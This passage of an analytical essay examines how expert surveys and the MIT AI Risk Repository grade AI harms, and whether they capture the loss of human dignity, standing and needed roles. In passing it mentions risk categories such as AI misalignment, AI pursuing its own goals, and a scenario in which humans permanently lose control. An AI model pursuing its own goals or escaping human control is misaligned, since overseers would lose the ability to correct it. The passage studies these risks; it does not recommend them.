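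The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. No risk fell below 5%. The biggest reductions, of 8 to 10 percentage points, were for dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics and AI misalignment. Experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, but higher starting estimates also leave more room for reduction, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

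Adding these percentages together would not give the probability of at least one catastrophe, because one event might count under several headings. The researchers did not ask for that probability separately. The estimates may also be too high. Domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. The researchers report that the estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but this is only loose agreement, since a 2% chance and a 20% chance also differ by a factor of ten.

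The survey also asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. Experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of 14 economic sectors, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. Arts and entertainment ranked low, with typical ratings of 2 or 3 out of 5, although the researchers say such sectors are still exposed to job displacement.

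### What each grade means

The experts used a table of anchors, which describe what each grade looks like for a given kind of harm. The researchers adapted the table from two earlier scales. Five of its ten columns appear here in shortened form.

| Grade | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor inconveniences | At most slight irregularities | At most a contained leak of basic data |
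| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Authoritarian takeover | From over 1 million people to a whole society |
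| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content and differential treatment. The top grade has no ceiling, so a disaster that killed two million people would get the same grade as human extinction. The survey's third route to catastrophe is intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, gives the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as examples.

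Version C of the test case reaches grade 5 on this scale if global democratic collapse includes a world in which people vote and nothing changes, whereas the laws exclude version C altogether.

Version B is much harder to grade. Nobody is hurt or poorer, elections work, and the case doesn't mention any loss of privacy. Lost standing doesn't fit under "differential treatment" either, because the anchors there describe discrimination, and in version B no group of people is less needed than any other. The best remaining candidate is human and civil rights. An expert who thinks people have a right to do work that somebody needs might give version B a 5, because everyone on Earth has lost that right. An expert who thinks people have a right only to income and a vote would give it a 1.

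Either expert would give versions A and B the same grade. Only the environmental column consistently distinguishes reversible from irreversible damage, although the word "lock-in" implies some permanence in the democracy column. A society that has lost its needed roles for 20 years therefore looks the same on most of the scale as one that has lost them forever.

### Lost agency and devalued effort

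Two of the 24 risks directly concern roles in which people are needed. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand key decisions to AI and then feel disempowered or unable to shape a fulfilling life. "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" covers the harm when AI produces what people used to be paid or admired for. In the survey, 127 experts claimed expertise in the first risk and only 51 in the second, the third-smallest group.

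Neither risk was among the five most severe, so neither had an average above 3.44. With pragmatic mitigations, experts gave each of them a chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, and even 5% is high for an outcome comparable to a million deaths.

The experts' written reasons help explain what these numbers measure. One expert assigned 10% to catastrophe from lost agency under business as usual, and 5% with mitigations, because gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values could cause systemic failures that cheap measures rarely address. Another assigned 10% to severe harm, citing suicides linked to daily reliance on AI for emotional support. This expert added that people in some industries may lose their sense of belonging and purpose, which could lead them to harm themselves or others.

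The violence that might follow a loss of purpose is a legitimate worry, but counting that violence measures the loss only indirectly. A man who loses his purpose and dies by suicide is counted under physical harm, while one who lives another forty years without purpose may not be counted at all.

The comments on devalued effort show the same difficulty, because the scale grades harm by deaths and dollars. One expert gave no weight to negligible harm because unemployed software-engineering graduates had already lost more than $10,000. The same expert counted self-driving features as devaluing human effort because they devalue the driver's attention, and expected 1 to 99 deaths from crashes. Inattentive drivers may well crash, but those crashes have little to do with whether anyone still values human skill.

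Other experts took a wider view without giving a number. One argued that economic and political systems already devalue human labour and that regulation would not stop AI from making this worse. Another feared a "slow burn" of job losses that would leave governments with large deficits and lead to unrest. The researchers chose a small selection of comments for clarity and representativeness, so these show how some experts reasoned but not how common each argument was.

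The survey's short horizon probably lowered the grades for slow losses. The experts had to judge harm up to 2030, and few people expect the world to have no need for human roles by then. Measuring harm only up to 2030 also leaves out one expert's reason for choosing lost agency as a top concern, which was that the worst outcomes may come later but the chance to prevent them may fall within these five years.

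### Severe risks and worrying risks

After the severity questions, the researchers asked all 272 experts to choose, from the full list of 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them over the same five years. This question did not use a scale of deaths and dollars, and experts did not have to specialize in the risks they chose.

More experts chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) than any other risk, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). Only three of these five were also among the five most severe. The other two, both risks to shared political life, replaced competitive dynamics and false information.

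Lost agency and devalued effort were in the top five of neither list, so by both measures most experts saw larger dangers elsewhere. The rank of a related risk, overreliance on AI, differed much more between the lists, at 20th by severity and 8th by concern. One expert who chose it wrote that overreliance develops silently, reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. The ten columns give no extra points for harm that is silent or self-reinforcing.

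The researchers offer two possible explanations for such differences. People may find some risks outside their own field especially vivid, or they may care about things that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. If the second explanation is right, the scale systematically undercounts slow losses. The ranks alone can't establish this, because different groups answered the two questions. A fairer test would compare the same specialists' answers to both questions. If experts on overreliance rated its severity low but still often chose it as a top concern, the second explanation would be more likely.

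### Comparing democracy with deaths

The researchers acknowledge that the anchors for different harms may not be equivalent. Authoritarian lock-in shares grade 5 with more than a million deaths, but they suggest its severity might be closer to that of more than 100 million.

Grade 5 has no ceiling, so this mismatch doesn't change the grade of lock-in, but it does affect lesser political harms. If an authoritarian takeover of one large country is as bad as two million deaths, the deaths would still be graded catastrophic and the takeover only severe, because the top grade for democratic norms requires a global collapse or a lock-in. Every lesser political harm would then sit about one grade too low.

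Other anchors produce grades that are too high. If hackers stole identifiable data on 1.1 million people, the theft would count as severe in the privacy column. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would get the same grade, though few of those whose data was stolen would consider the two equally bad.

Even the two numeric columns don't match, because the dollar loss per casualty varies across the scale. Grade 3 pairs $1 million to $100 million with 1 to 99 casualties, or about $1 million per casualty. The top of grade 4 pairs $10 billion with a million deaths, or $10,000 each, while the bottom of grade 5 implies $100,000. California's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured implies $20 million per person. Anyone who uses these scales to convert one kind of harm into another is applying these ratios, though nobody meant them as prices for a life.

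Part of the mismatch came from a late change to the scale, which originally set the lower limit for catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. Six experts tested the scale by thinking aloud as they filled in the survey, and they found this limit too low because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, in line with other work on global catastrophes. But severe losses still ended at $10 billion, which left a gap, and one participant asked which grade to choose for a loss in between. Several published comments refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion, which isn't on the final scale.

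It is also unclear whether to count gross or net harm. The participant who noticed the gap imagined a million software engineers, each earning $100,000, who lose a year's work. Their combined loss of $100 billion is catastrophic on the scale, even if cheap software benefits everyone else by far more. The scale can therefore grade a temporary loss of wages as a catastrophe, but it doesn't grade a permanent loss of usefulness if the workers are still paid.

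An expert must combine ten scores into one judgement. If version C scores 5 for democratic norms and 1 for everything else, its worst score is 5 and its average is 1.4. The word "or" in the definition of catastrophe supports using the worst score. But the researchers accept that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and neglected the others.

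### One loss, several grades

Suppose that half of a country's 40 million adults lose every role in which anyone needs them, then get those roles back after ten years. The state replaces their income throughout, and nobody dies. The scale has no column for this loss, so an expert who wants to grade it must use an anchor from another column.

One way to grade the loss of roles is to convert it into deaths, much as health economists weigh years of illness against years of life. If 20 million people lose their roles for ten years, the loss covers 200 million person-years. If a typical death takes away 40 years of life, a million deaths take away 40 million years. The loss of roles is therefore as bad as a million deaths if it removes a fifth of the value of each year, because 200 million × 0.2 = 40 million.

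Another way to measure the harm is to ask how much people would pay to keep their roles. Over 200 million person-years, the loss would reach the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion if people would pay an average of just $500 a year.

| Borrowed anchor | Assumption | Equivalent harm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | The loss takes 10% of the value of each year | 500,000 deaths | Severe |
| Deaths | The loss takes 30% of the value of each year | 1.5 million deaths | Catastrophic |
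| Money | Each person would pay $40 a year | $8 billion | Severe |
| Money | Each person would pay $300 a year | $60 billion | None, because it falls in the gap |
| Money | Each person would pay $1,000 a year | $200 billion | Catastrophic |

Someone could easily believe both that being unneeded spoils a tenth of a person's life and that most people would pay $1,000 a year to avoid it. With those same beliefs, they would grade the loss as severe using one anchor and catastrophic using the other.

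The researchers think agreeing on equivalent anchors would take a separate Delphi study. Such a study could ask experts whether it is worse for 20 million people to go unneeded for ten years or for 500,000 people to die. Many would dislike the question, and some would refuse to answer it. But an expert who avoids it and uses only the ten existing columns could reasonably give the loss a 1, because nobody in the example is injured or loses money.

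## Dignity, standing and role as three different losses

Anyone adding a column for lost roles to a severity scale must first decide what people are losing. Dignity, standing and usefulness are different things, though writers on AI often conflate them. Enslaved farmworkers were essential to a large Roman estate but had almost no standing, while an idle duke has plenty of standing even if nobody needs anything he does. On most modern views, the duke and the farmworkers have equal dignity.

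### Dignity as worth and as rank

Many philosophers and lawyers hold that dignity is inherent, meaning that people have it because of what they are and cannot lose it through anything they do or suffer. Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, and so can be replaced by an equivalent, from things that have dignity and no equivalent. When an agency replaces a translator with software, it finds an equivalent for her translations but not for her. Kant also based dignity on the capacity for morality, so being slower than a machine, or worse at languages, does not reduce a person's dignity.

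Human rights treaties use similar language. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derives its rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person", but doesn't define the phrase.

Catholic teaching bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, applies this teaching to AI. It warns that anyone who treats the two kinds of intelligence as nearly the same may start to value people for the work they can do. It says that a person's worth does not depend on skills or success, and that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering older person all have full dignity. Yet it also says that humanity would suffer if technology replaced more and more human work. Both claims can be true only if people who lose their work can lose something important without losing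 any dignity.

If dignity is an inherent worth that nothing can remove, it seems odd to say that AI threatens it. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that people say slavery takes dignity away and also that nothing can. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) offer the charitable reading that people who report a violation of dignity most likely mean that somebody ignored it, though it was still there. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, compares this to a man who is legally free but kept in chains by mistake. We can say without contradiction that he is free and that he ought to be freed.

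Waldron prefers to think of dignity as a rank. A king's dignity once differed from a bishop's, and a peasant had nothing comparable. Modern human dignity is still a high rank, but everyone holds it, as "nobility for the common man". In the follow-up lecture, *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, Waldron describes this status as legal, political and social.

The two views call for different responses, because we protect or treasure a thing of great worth but respect and defer to someone of high rank. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court rejected a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, on the grounds that even doomed passengers keep their dignity. Waldron admires the decision but thinks the court used "dignity" to mean a worth that forbids trading some lives for others. A judge's position is a better model for dignity as rank. Rules against contempt of court, decent pay and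 formal modes of address protect that rank, but it also consists of powers and responsibilities.

This difference matters for AI because powers can become empty but inherent worth cannot. Waldron also mentions the political theorist Hannah Arendt's account of ancient Athens, where male citizens treated one another as equals because it made a certain kind of politics possible, not because they believed they were equal by nature. If human dignity works like this, no discovery about the abilities of machines could refute it, but people could stop bothering to confer that rank on one another.

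### Respect and self-respect

A castaway on an empty island keeps his inherent dignity, but he has no standing, because nobody is there to give him any.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no settled agreement on how to understand respect. The most common approach, Mordacci notes in *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, follows the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who in 1977 distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect. *Recognition respect* means giving proper weight to what somebody is when we decide how to act, and people owe it equally to everyone. *Appraisal respect* is esteem for somebody's merits, so it varies from person to person. A court shows recognition respect when it listens as fairly to a bad surgeon as to a good one, while patients show appraisal respect when they ask for the good surgeon.

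Standing includes both recognition respect and appraisal respect. Recognition respect is the respect others owe a person because of their dignity, so anyone who violates a person's dignity also denies them that part of their standing. People can lose appraisal respect, or esteem, without anyone violating their dignity. Surgeons would lose some, for example, if software made their skills less impressive.

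Mordacci distinguishes hierarchical respect, meaning respect for superiors, from egalitarian respect, and argues that the hierarchical kind is more fundamental. The egalitarian kind came mainly from the Enlightenment, especially Kant. Waldron's idea of universal nobility is a good example of building equal respect out of the habit of ranking people. If Mordacci is right, equal respect may be less secure than human rights declarations make it sound, since the habit of ranking is much older.

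Standing also affects what people think of themselves. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) describes self-respect as a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, together with confidence in one's ability to carry it out. Rawls counts it among the primary goods, which people need whatever else they want, because without it nothing may seem worth doing. A government can provide only the *social bases* of self-respect, which are the conditions that help people to have it.

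AI could make people's work seem pointless to them without reducing their ability to do it. An amateur composer who hears software produce better songs in seconds can still write songs as well as before, but she may no longer see the point. Equal rights might not help her much. Some of Rawls's critics argue that equal liberty may assure citizens of their equal status but won't convince them that their aims are valuable. *Three kinds of self-respect in Rawls* treats this second kind of assurance, "value-confidence", as a separate form of self-respect. It compares the difference between equal status and value-confidence to the difference between a society's basic institutions and its communities of interests. The composer might get more value-confidence from a choir that sings her songs than from equal rights.

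Rawls also uses self-respect to limit inequality. He argues that a just society should secure a confident sense of worth for its least favoured members, which restricts how much hierarchy it can allow. For example, he says education should not depend solely on the economic return from trained abilities, because it also enriches people's personal and social lives. In version B of the test case, in which people are permanently unneeded but still govern themselves, the economic return on training a human doctor would be zero, but Rawls's other reason for education, that it enriches people's lives, would still apply.

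### Being needed and being paid

A person has a meaningful role if others need their contribution and can see that they need it. Pay is a poor guide to whether others need the contribution.

| | Needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | A night nurse | A clerk whose reports nobody reads |
| Unpaid | A volunteer on a lifeboat | A man who solves crosswords alone |

It matters whether people can see the need for someone's work. Suppose a clerk writes a monthly report for 20 years, then finds the reports in a cupboard, still in their unopened envelopes. Her income hasn't changed, and she hasn't lost a role, because she never had one. She has lost the belief that she had one, and with it perhaps some self-respect. An unnoticed carer has the opposite problem, because the need is real but nobody acknowledges it.

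A person can be needed without being irreplaceable. A hospital can usually find another night nurse, but it needs somebody to work the shift, and whoever does the work has a role. The role disappears only when the ward would run just as well with no nurse. That makes losing a job to a better candidate different from losing it to a machine that can do everybody's job, since the unsuccessful candidate can apply elsewhere.

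State payments can fully replace lost pay, but they can't make somebody needed. The Vatican describes work as more than a way to earn one's daily bread, because it also gives people a share of responsibility for the world. We would need surveys and studies of unemployment, not just a definition, to find out whether most people would miss that responsibility.

### Four cases

A woman applies to rent a flat. An AI system reads her bank records and rental history, gives her a score and rejects her, and nobody at the letting agency looks at the file. On the inherent view, the agency has violated her dignity but not removed it. The Vatican objects to identifying a unique person with a set of data, and to using past behaviour to deny someone the chance to change. She has also lost some standing, because nobody at the agency gave her any weight in the decision. Her roles are unaffected. (The letting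 agent who used to interview tenants may well have lost one.)

A human clerk with a fixed points table could have treated the rejected applicant the same way, so the violation is not unique to AI. Accepted applicants also get scores that nobody checks, but few of them would complain, so some of the anger at such systems is probably about the result. Rueda and colleagues recommend naming the more concrete worry behind a complaint about dignity. Here it might be that nobody heard her side, and an appeal to a person with the power to overrule the score would largely fix that.

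The chess champion has lost much less. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and no human can now compete with the best chess programs. Nobody violated the champion's dignity. The champion has lost a minor role as an adviser, because anyone who wants the strongest move now uses a program. But tournaments still need human players, because spectators want to see what people can do. The champion also keeps most of the appraisal respect, with a small loss of standing because the title now means the best human player rather than the best player of any kind.

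An essay in Prospect warns that a purely instrumental view of intelligence will easily make human intelligence seem obsolete. Chess players escaped this because their audience never took that view of chess and watches for the contest. Other trades may not be as fortunate, because their customers often want only the result. Most people who order a translation, for example, just want to read the document.

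Suppose a translator like Sarah Michele, whose work had dwindled to correcting AI output, received her full former income for life. Her dignity would be intact, but nobody would need her translations. Her standing is harder to predict, because her neighbours might respect her as a retired expert or resent her as someone who gets money for nothing. She would have lost her role as a translator, but she might still have others, perhaps as a mother or a school governor.

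The last case is a citizen whose consent the state no longer needs. Governments have depended on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and a government can fall if enough of them refuse to obey. Suppose AI systems produce the wealth, run the offices and guard the borders instead. The government is competent and polite, but a general strike would no longer threaten it.

The citizen has lost a role, since the state would function just as well without her cooperation. Her standing is insecure even if officials treat her kindly, because they could stop at any time and she could do little about it. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, argues that political engagement is valuable partly because agency is valuable, and that anyone who cares about agency should also want people to be less vulnerable to one another's power. On this argument, kind treatment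 doesn't make up for the lost influence.

Whether the citizen loses dignity depends on the theory. On the inherent view, she keeps all of it, and the government violates it only if it actually disregards her. On Waldron's view, dignity is a rank that includes political status, and it loses some of its substance when the government can safely ignore her. Kant also sometimes wrote of dignity as a rank, and said that everyone has at least the dignity of a citizen. But needing someone's consent is different from having a duty to obtain it. A state that could easily ignore its voters may still obey a constitution that forbids this, in which case the citizen loses her bargaining power but keeps her political rank. Version B assumes that this arrangement lasts, while in version C, where humans have permanently lost control, it has failed.

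| Case | Dignity | Standing | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant judged only by an algorithm | Violated, but not lost | Lower, because nobody considers her | Unaffected |
| Chess champion | Intact | Slightly lower | Mostly intact |
| Translator on full income | Intact | Uncertain | Lost |
| Citizen whose consent the state does not need | Intact on the inherent view, weakened on the rank view | Insecure | Lost |

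### The argument from lost superiority

In version B everyone is in the translator's position, so nobody can look down on anyone else for being unneeded. Some people would still say that humanity as a whole had come down in the world. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human standing rests partly on superior ability.
2. AI surpasses that ability.
3. So human standing falls.

Standing plausibly rests partly on ability. People admire surgeons and composers for what they can do, and according to Rueda and colleagues, the idea of inherent human dignity grew out of the belief that humans are different from and superior to other species. But because ability is only part of the basis for standing, being surpassed could lower standing only partly. The effect also depends on whether people value an ability because it is useful or because it is superior. When a better doctor moves to a village,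 the existing doctor is no worse at medicine than before, but the villagers may think less of her.

AI surpasses human ability at chess, and the test case assumes that it does so at all work. It doesn't follow that AI surpasses people in everything they respect in one another. For example, someone might admire a friend's courage. Courage requires having something to lose, and it is unclear whether an AI system does.

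The conclusion is also ambiguous. If "standing" means appraisal respect, the argument is somewhat persuasive, though people may still admire a human achievement after a machine has surpassed it, as the chess champion shows. If it means recognition respect, the argument depends on the much stronger premise that people deserve consideration because of their superior abilities.

Almost everyone thinks that newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities deserve full consideration, even though newborns can't translate, diagnose or play chess and some people with these disabilities never will. If that view is right, this consideration doesn't depend on superior ability, and people can't lose it because AI surpasses them.

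The objection is awkward for some theories of dignity as well. Pope John Paul II criticized equating personal dignity with the ability to communicate explicitly, since this leaves no place for the unborn or the dying. Waldron accepts that an account based on rank has to cover infants and profoundly disabled people. He borrows an answer from John Locke, who wrote that children are born *to* a state of equality, though not yet *in* it. They resemble the heir to a title, who has a claim to the rank before holding it. The comparison works well for a healthy baby but is less convincing for someone who will never be able to exercise the rank, because an heir normally expects to inherit.

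A defender of the argument from lost superiority can reply that moral worth differs from social rank. The objection shows that people with severe disabilities have the same worth as anyone else, but many societies have still given them a low rank. Other people have pitied them, spoken over them or left them out, even while formally recognising their equal dignity. The Vatican's note quotes Pope Francis's complaint that the current economic model seems to do little to help "the slow, the weak, or the less talented" find opportunities. If AI made everyone slow by comparison, everyone might be treated as slower people are now.

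This reply is good, but it weakens the argument it defends by dropping the claim that AI could reduce human worth and making the fall in standing depend on how people choose to treat those who are less able. A society that treats its disabled members well shows that ability need not determine rank. In version B, AI systems would outrank humans only if humans regarded them as superiors. People don't usually defer to a calculator, but they would find it harder to regard a machine that runs the hospitals and explains itself politely as a mere tool.

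Rueda and colleagues mention the philosopher J. S. Gordon, who argues that an AI system with certain properties could have dignity in Kant's sense. If dignity is inherent worth, this takes nothing from humans, because there is no fixed supply. If dignity is a high rank, AI dignity is more of a problem, since a rank can only be high compared with something. However, Waldron contrasts this high rank with servile ones such as slavery, and all people can stand well above those however many intelligent machines there are.

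### What "superhuman" implies

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that the way people talk about AI is already lowering human standing. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. In Vallor's view, calling such a system more than human implies that being human is mainly a matter of solving problems. The comparison then leaves out everything else about people and makes them look like slow machines.

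If this is right, human standing can fall without AI surpassing anyone, because standing depends on what people believe. Vallor expects people to hear repeatedly that they are slower, less rational and "less valuable than our AI mirrors", according to a review of Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

Vallor also describes how a low opinion of human judgement could become self-fulfilling, because a society that holds it will use human judgement less and may eventually get worse at it. People acquire virtues by practising them, so they lose moral skill if automated reasoning crowds out moral and political reasoning. Vallor calls this "moral deskilling", the magazine Comment reports. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, likewise argues that people are likely to get worse at everyday judgements, such as whom to hire, as they make fewer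 of them.

The Vatican similarly objects to the word "intelligence", arguing in its note that in people the word refers to a faculty of the whole person, including the body and relationships with others, whereas in AI it refers only to performing tasks. Vallor doesn't rely on theology, but both hold that a list of tasks leaves out most of what makes people valuable.

One weakness of Vallor's argument is that "superhuman" often has a narrow meaning. A chess program with superhuman strength beats every human player, but few people conclude that it is better than they are in general. To test whether wider use of the word changes how people value themselves, researchers could describe the same system to different groups as "superhuman" or as "faster and more accurate". Vallor's argument also relies on AI systems having no inner experience. If some later turned out to have it, part of the contrast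 would disappear.

The distinction between outperforming people and being more than human doesn't depend on AI being weak, so it still holds as AI improves. In version B, a retired surgeon could accept that the machine is a better surgeon without accepting that it ranks above her. This would protect her standing, at least in her own eyes, but she would still have no patients.

### A word without a definition

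Rueda and colleagues complain that policymakers invoke dignity without explaining it. The EU AI Act uses the word six times, as both a value and a right, but never defines it. A United Nations report on governing AI links dignity to many concerns, from manipulation and surveillance to AI-assisted targeting. Reviews of ethical guidelines for AI find that dignity is one of the most common principles, though its meaning is often unclear.

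The word "dignity" is so flexible that writers have used it both to defend and to oppose robots that care for older people. A man who needs help in the bath might feel less exposed with a robot, or he might feel that his family had handed him over to a machine. Both feelings are reasonable, and calling each of them a matter of dignity doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy the robot. Rueda and colleagues prefer to name the specific harm, such as discrimination or a loss of autonomy.

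Waldron agrees that the law has no standard definition of dignity, but thinks patient analysis can make sense of how lawyers use the term. Vagueness is also useful because people who disagree about God, Kant and rank can all sign a treaty that protects dignity, even though they might never agree on a definition.

The vagueness causes more trouble in a list of risks, where somebody has to decide what belongs under each heading. IBM, for instance, lists an "impact on human dignity" among the risks of AI. If a company reads "dignity" here in the inherent sense, it will look for people whom its systems treat as mere data. It will find the woman who applied for the flat but miss the translator on full income, because nobody has treated the translator badly.

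## Where broad catalogues of AI harm place these losses

IBM uses "dignity" in yet another way. *Impact on human dignity risk for AI* describes the risk that workers come to see AI agents as better at their jobs and suffer a decline in self-worth and wellbeing. They may feel devalued, or feel that others treat them as mere data points. Both depend on how workers feel, so the entry is about self-respect. A translator on full income would count if the software made her feel worthless, but not if it left her self-worth intact.

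IBM at least gives this loss its own heading. Other broad catalogues tend to divide it among headings meant for something else, such as jobs, copyright or control over decisions. The AI Risk Repository is the best place to see this because it compiles other catalogues.

### How Slattery and colleagues built the repository

Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases and preprint servers for existing taxonomies, then followed up references and expert suggestions. They found 17,288 different documents and screened the titles and abstracts of 7,945, using software that learns from earlier decisions which documents to check next. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Later recommendations added 31, for a total of 74.

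The team copied each document's risk categories and subcategories, keeping the original wording where possible, and sorted them in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed. The domain taxonomy groups risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

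The team adapted both taxonomies from existing schemes. For each, it tried to fit the risks into the existing scheme, changed the classes that didn't work, and repeated the process until all the relevant risks had a place. It based the causal taxonomy on one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who later named the loss of purpose "ikigai risk". It based the domain taxonomy on a 2022 list of dangers from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. That list had no class for lost purpose or standing. Its nearest class, "undermining creative economies", became the repository's class for the devaluation of human effort. An early title for the class on lost agency mentioned a loss of "meaning", but the team dropped the word when it revised its labels.

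The team excluded book chapters, commentaries and anything not in English. It also excluded documents about a single kind of risk, because it wanted broad classifications. A paper solely about the loss of purpose would therefore not qualify, while a general catalogue with one line on the subject would. This makes the repository useful for learning what general catalogues contain, but a poor measure of how much anyone has written about a particular loss.

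### Three subdomains that come close

| Subdomain | Share of frameworks | Share of risks | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% | Handing decisions to AI, fading skills, helplessness |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% | 4% | Job losses, lower pay, duller work |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% | Copying, creators' income, uniform culture |

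The share of frameworks counts each document once, while the share of risks gives more weight to documents that divide risks into many categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version took about 770 risk categories from 43 documents, or about 18 each. The nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 600, or about 67 each. A few very detailed documents that barely cover human standing could therefore lower the share of risks in all three subdomains.

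Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. These percentages measure only how often each risk is listed, not how important it is, because the repository does not record likelihood or severity. The severity ratings for these subdomains come from the separate survey of 272 experts.

The 32% for devalued effort is the easiest figure to misread. The short definition on the repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, includes "reduced appreciation for human skills", so anyone who read only that definition might conclude that nearly a third of frameworks deal with human standing.

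The longer description in the paper's supplement is mostly about copyright, creators' income and culture. It begins with companies that train AI on copyrighted work without permission, and with models that reproduce the work or imitate its style. Creators may then struggle to earn a living, and the law offers them no secure remedy. AI-generated works may also make culture more uniform, and an AI system might use Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander art without respecting what its symbols mean. The description doesn't discuss people who lose the admiration of others because a machine has surpassed their skill.

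The team drew on the risks it had sorted when writing these descriptions, so 32% is probably much too high as a measure of attention to standing. The description cites only documents from the repository's first version, and documents added later may have more on standing. But the figure also includes some ideas more than once, since three of the 23 frameworks in this subdomain are successive taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues. The subdomain contains only about 30 risks, so someone could settle the question by reading them all.

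Copying can affect standing. A novelist whose style a model imitates without credit loses recognition as well as royalties, and careless use of sacred art disrespects a whole people. A copyright payment would compensate the novelist for the lost royalties, but it wouldn't make readers value human novels more.

The subdomain on lost agency comes closer to a loss of role. Its description covers people who think less for themselves, people who let AI steer their careers and relationships, and organisations that hand over control to stay competitive. It also covers the possibility that widespread automation could put people out of work and create a growing sense of helplessness. But most of this is about who makes decisions, and a person can make all the decisions in her own life without anyone needing her. The citizens in version B of the test case are in roughly that position, since they still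 govern themselves but are permanently unneeded.

This subdomain also covers harms of very different scales. Chin's framework for catastrophic risks has an entry in it, presumably because it includes a gradual loss of human control. The 34% therefore combines concerns about an app choosing someone's dinner and a society losing the ability to overrule its machines.

In the causal taxonomy, the coders put half the risks in the subdomain on lost agency under "other" because they could not name either humans or AI systems as the cause. By contrast, they attributed 81% of fraud and scam risks to humans. We would expect the high share of "other" if lost agency came from many small choices by people and systems together. But the coders also used "other" for unclear cases, so the high share could also mean that authors describe lost agency vaguely.

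The subdomain on inequality and job quality is the most common of the three and the least related to standing. It covers unemployment, more monotonous jobs, and workers who accept worse conditions because an employer could replace them. None of these harms occur in Version B, because everyone has a secure income and nobody depends on an employer.

### An overview of catastrophes

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) catalogues the worst things AI might do. Slattery and colleagues classified its risks under six subdomains: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, power centralisation, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and AI that pursues its own goals. They classified none under lost agency, job quality or devalued effort.

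Hendrycks and colleagues did consider these subjects. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, cites their work for its warning that mass unemployment could devastate large parts of the population. The repository's filing rule probably explains why these subjects appear to be missing. One coder placed each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, even though the team accepts that many risks belong in several. If a catalogue presents unemployment as one result of a race between companies, the whole risk goes under competitive dynamics.

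A 2022 catalogue with the same first author does have an entry under lost agency. The gap in the 2023 coding therefore shows only that the loss had no heading of its own, not that nobody had thought about it. Headings still matter, because Slattery and colleagues recommend that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design.

Here is how the repository codes five frameworks:

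| Framework | Lost agency (5.2) | Job quality (6.2) | Devalued effort (6.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | No | No | No |
| Chin | Yes | No | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for the International AI Safety Report is already out of date. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops copyright, along with bias, privacy and environmental harm. It also has a section on human autonomy. Under the same coding rules, lost agency would probably change to "yes" and devalued effort to "no", although neither change would have much to do with human standing.

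### Causes, qualities and self-rule

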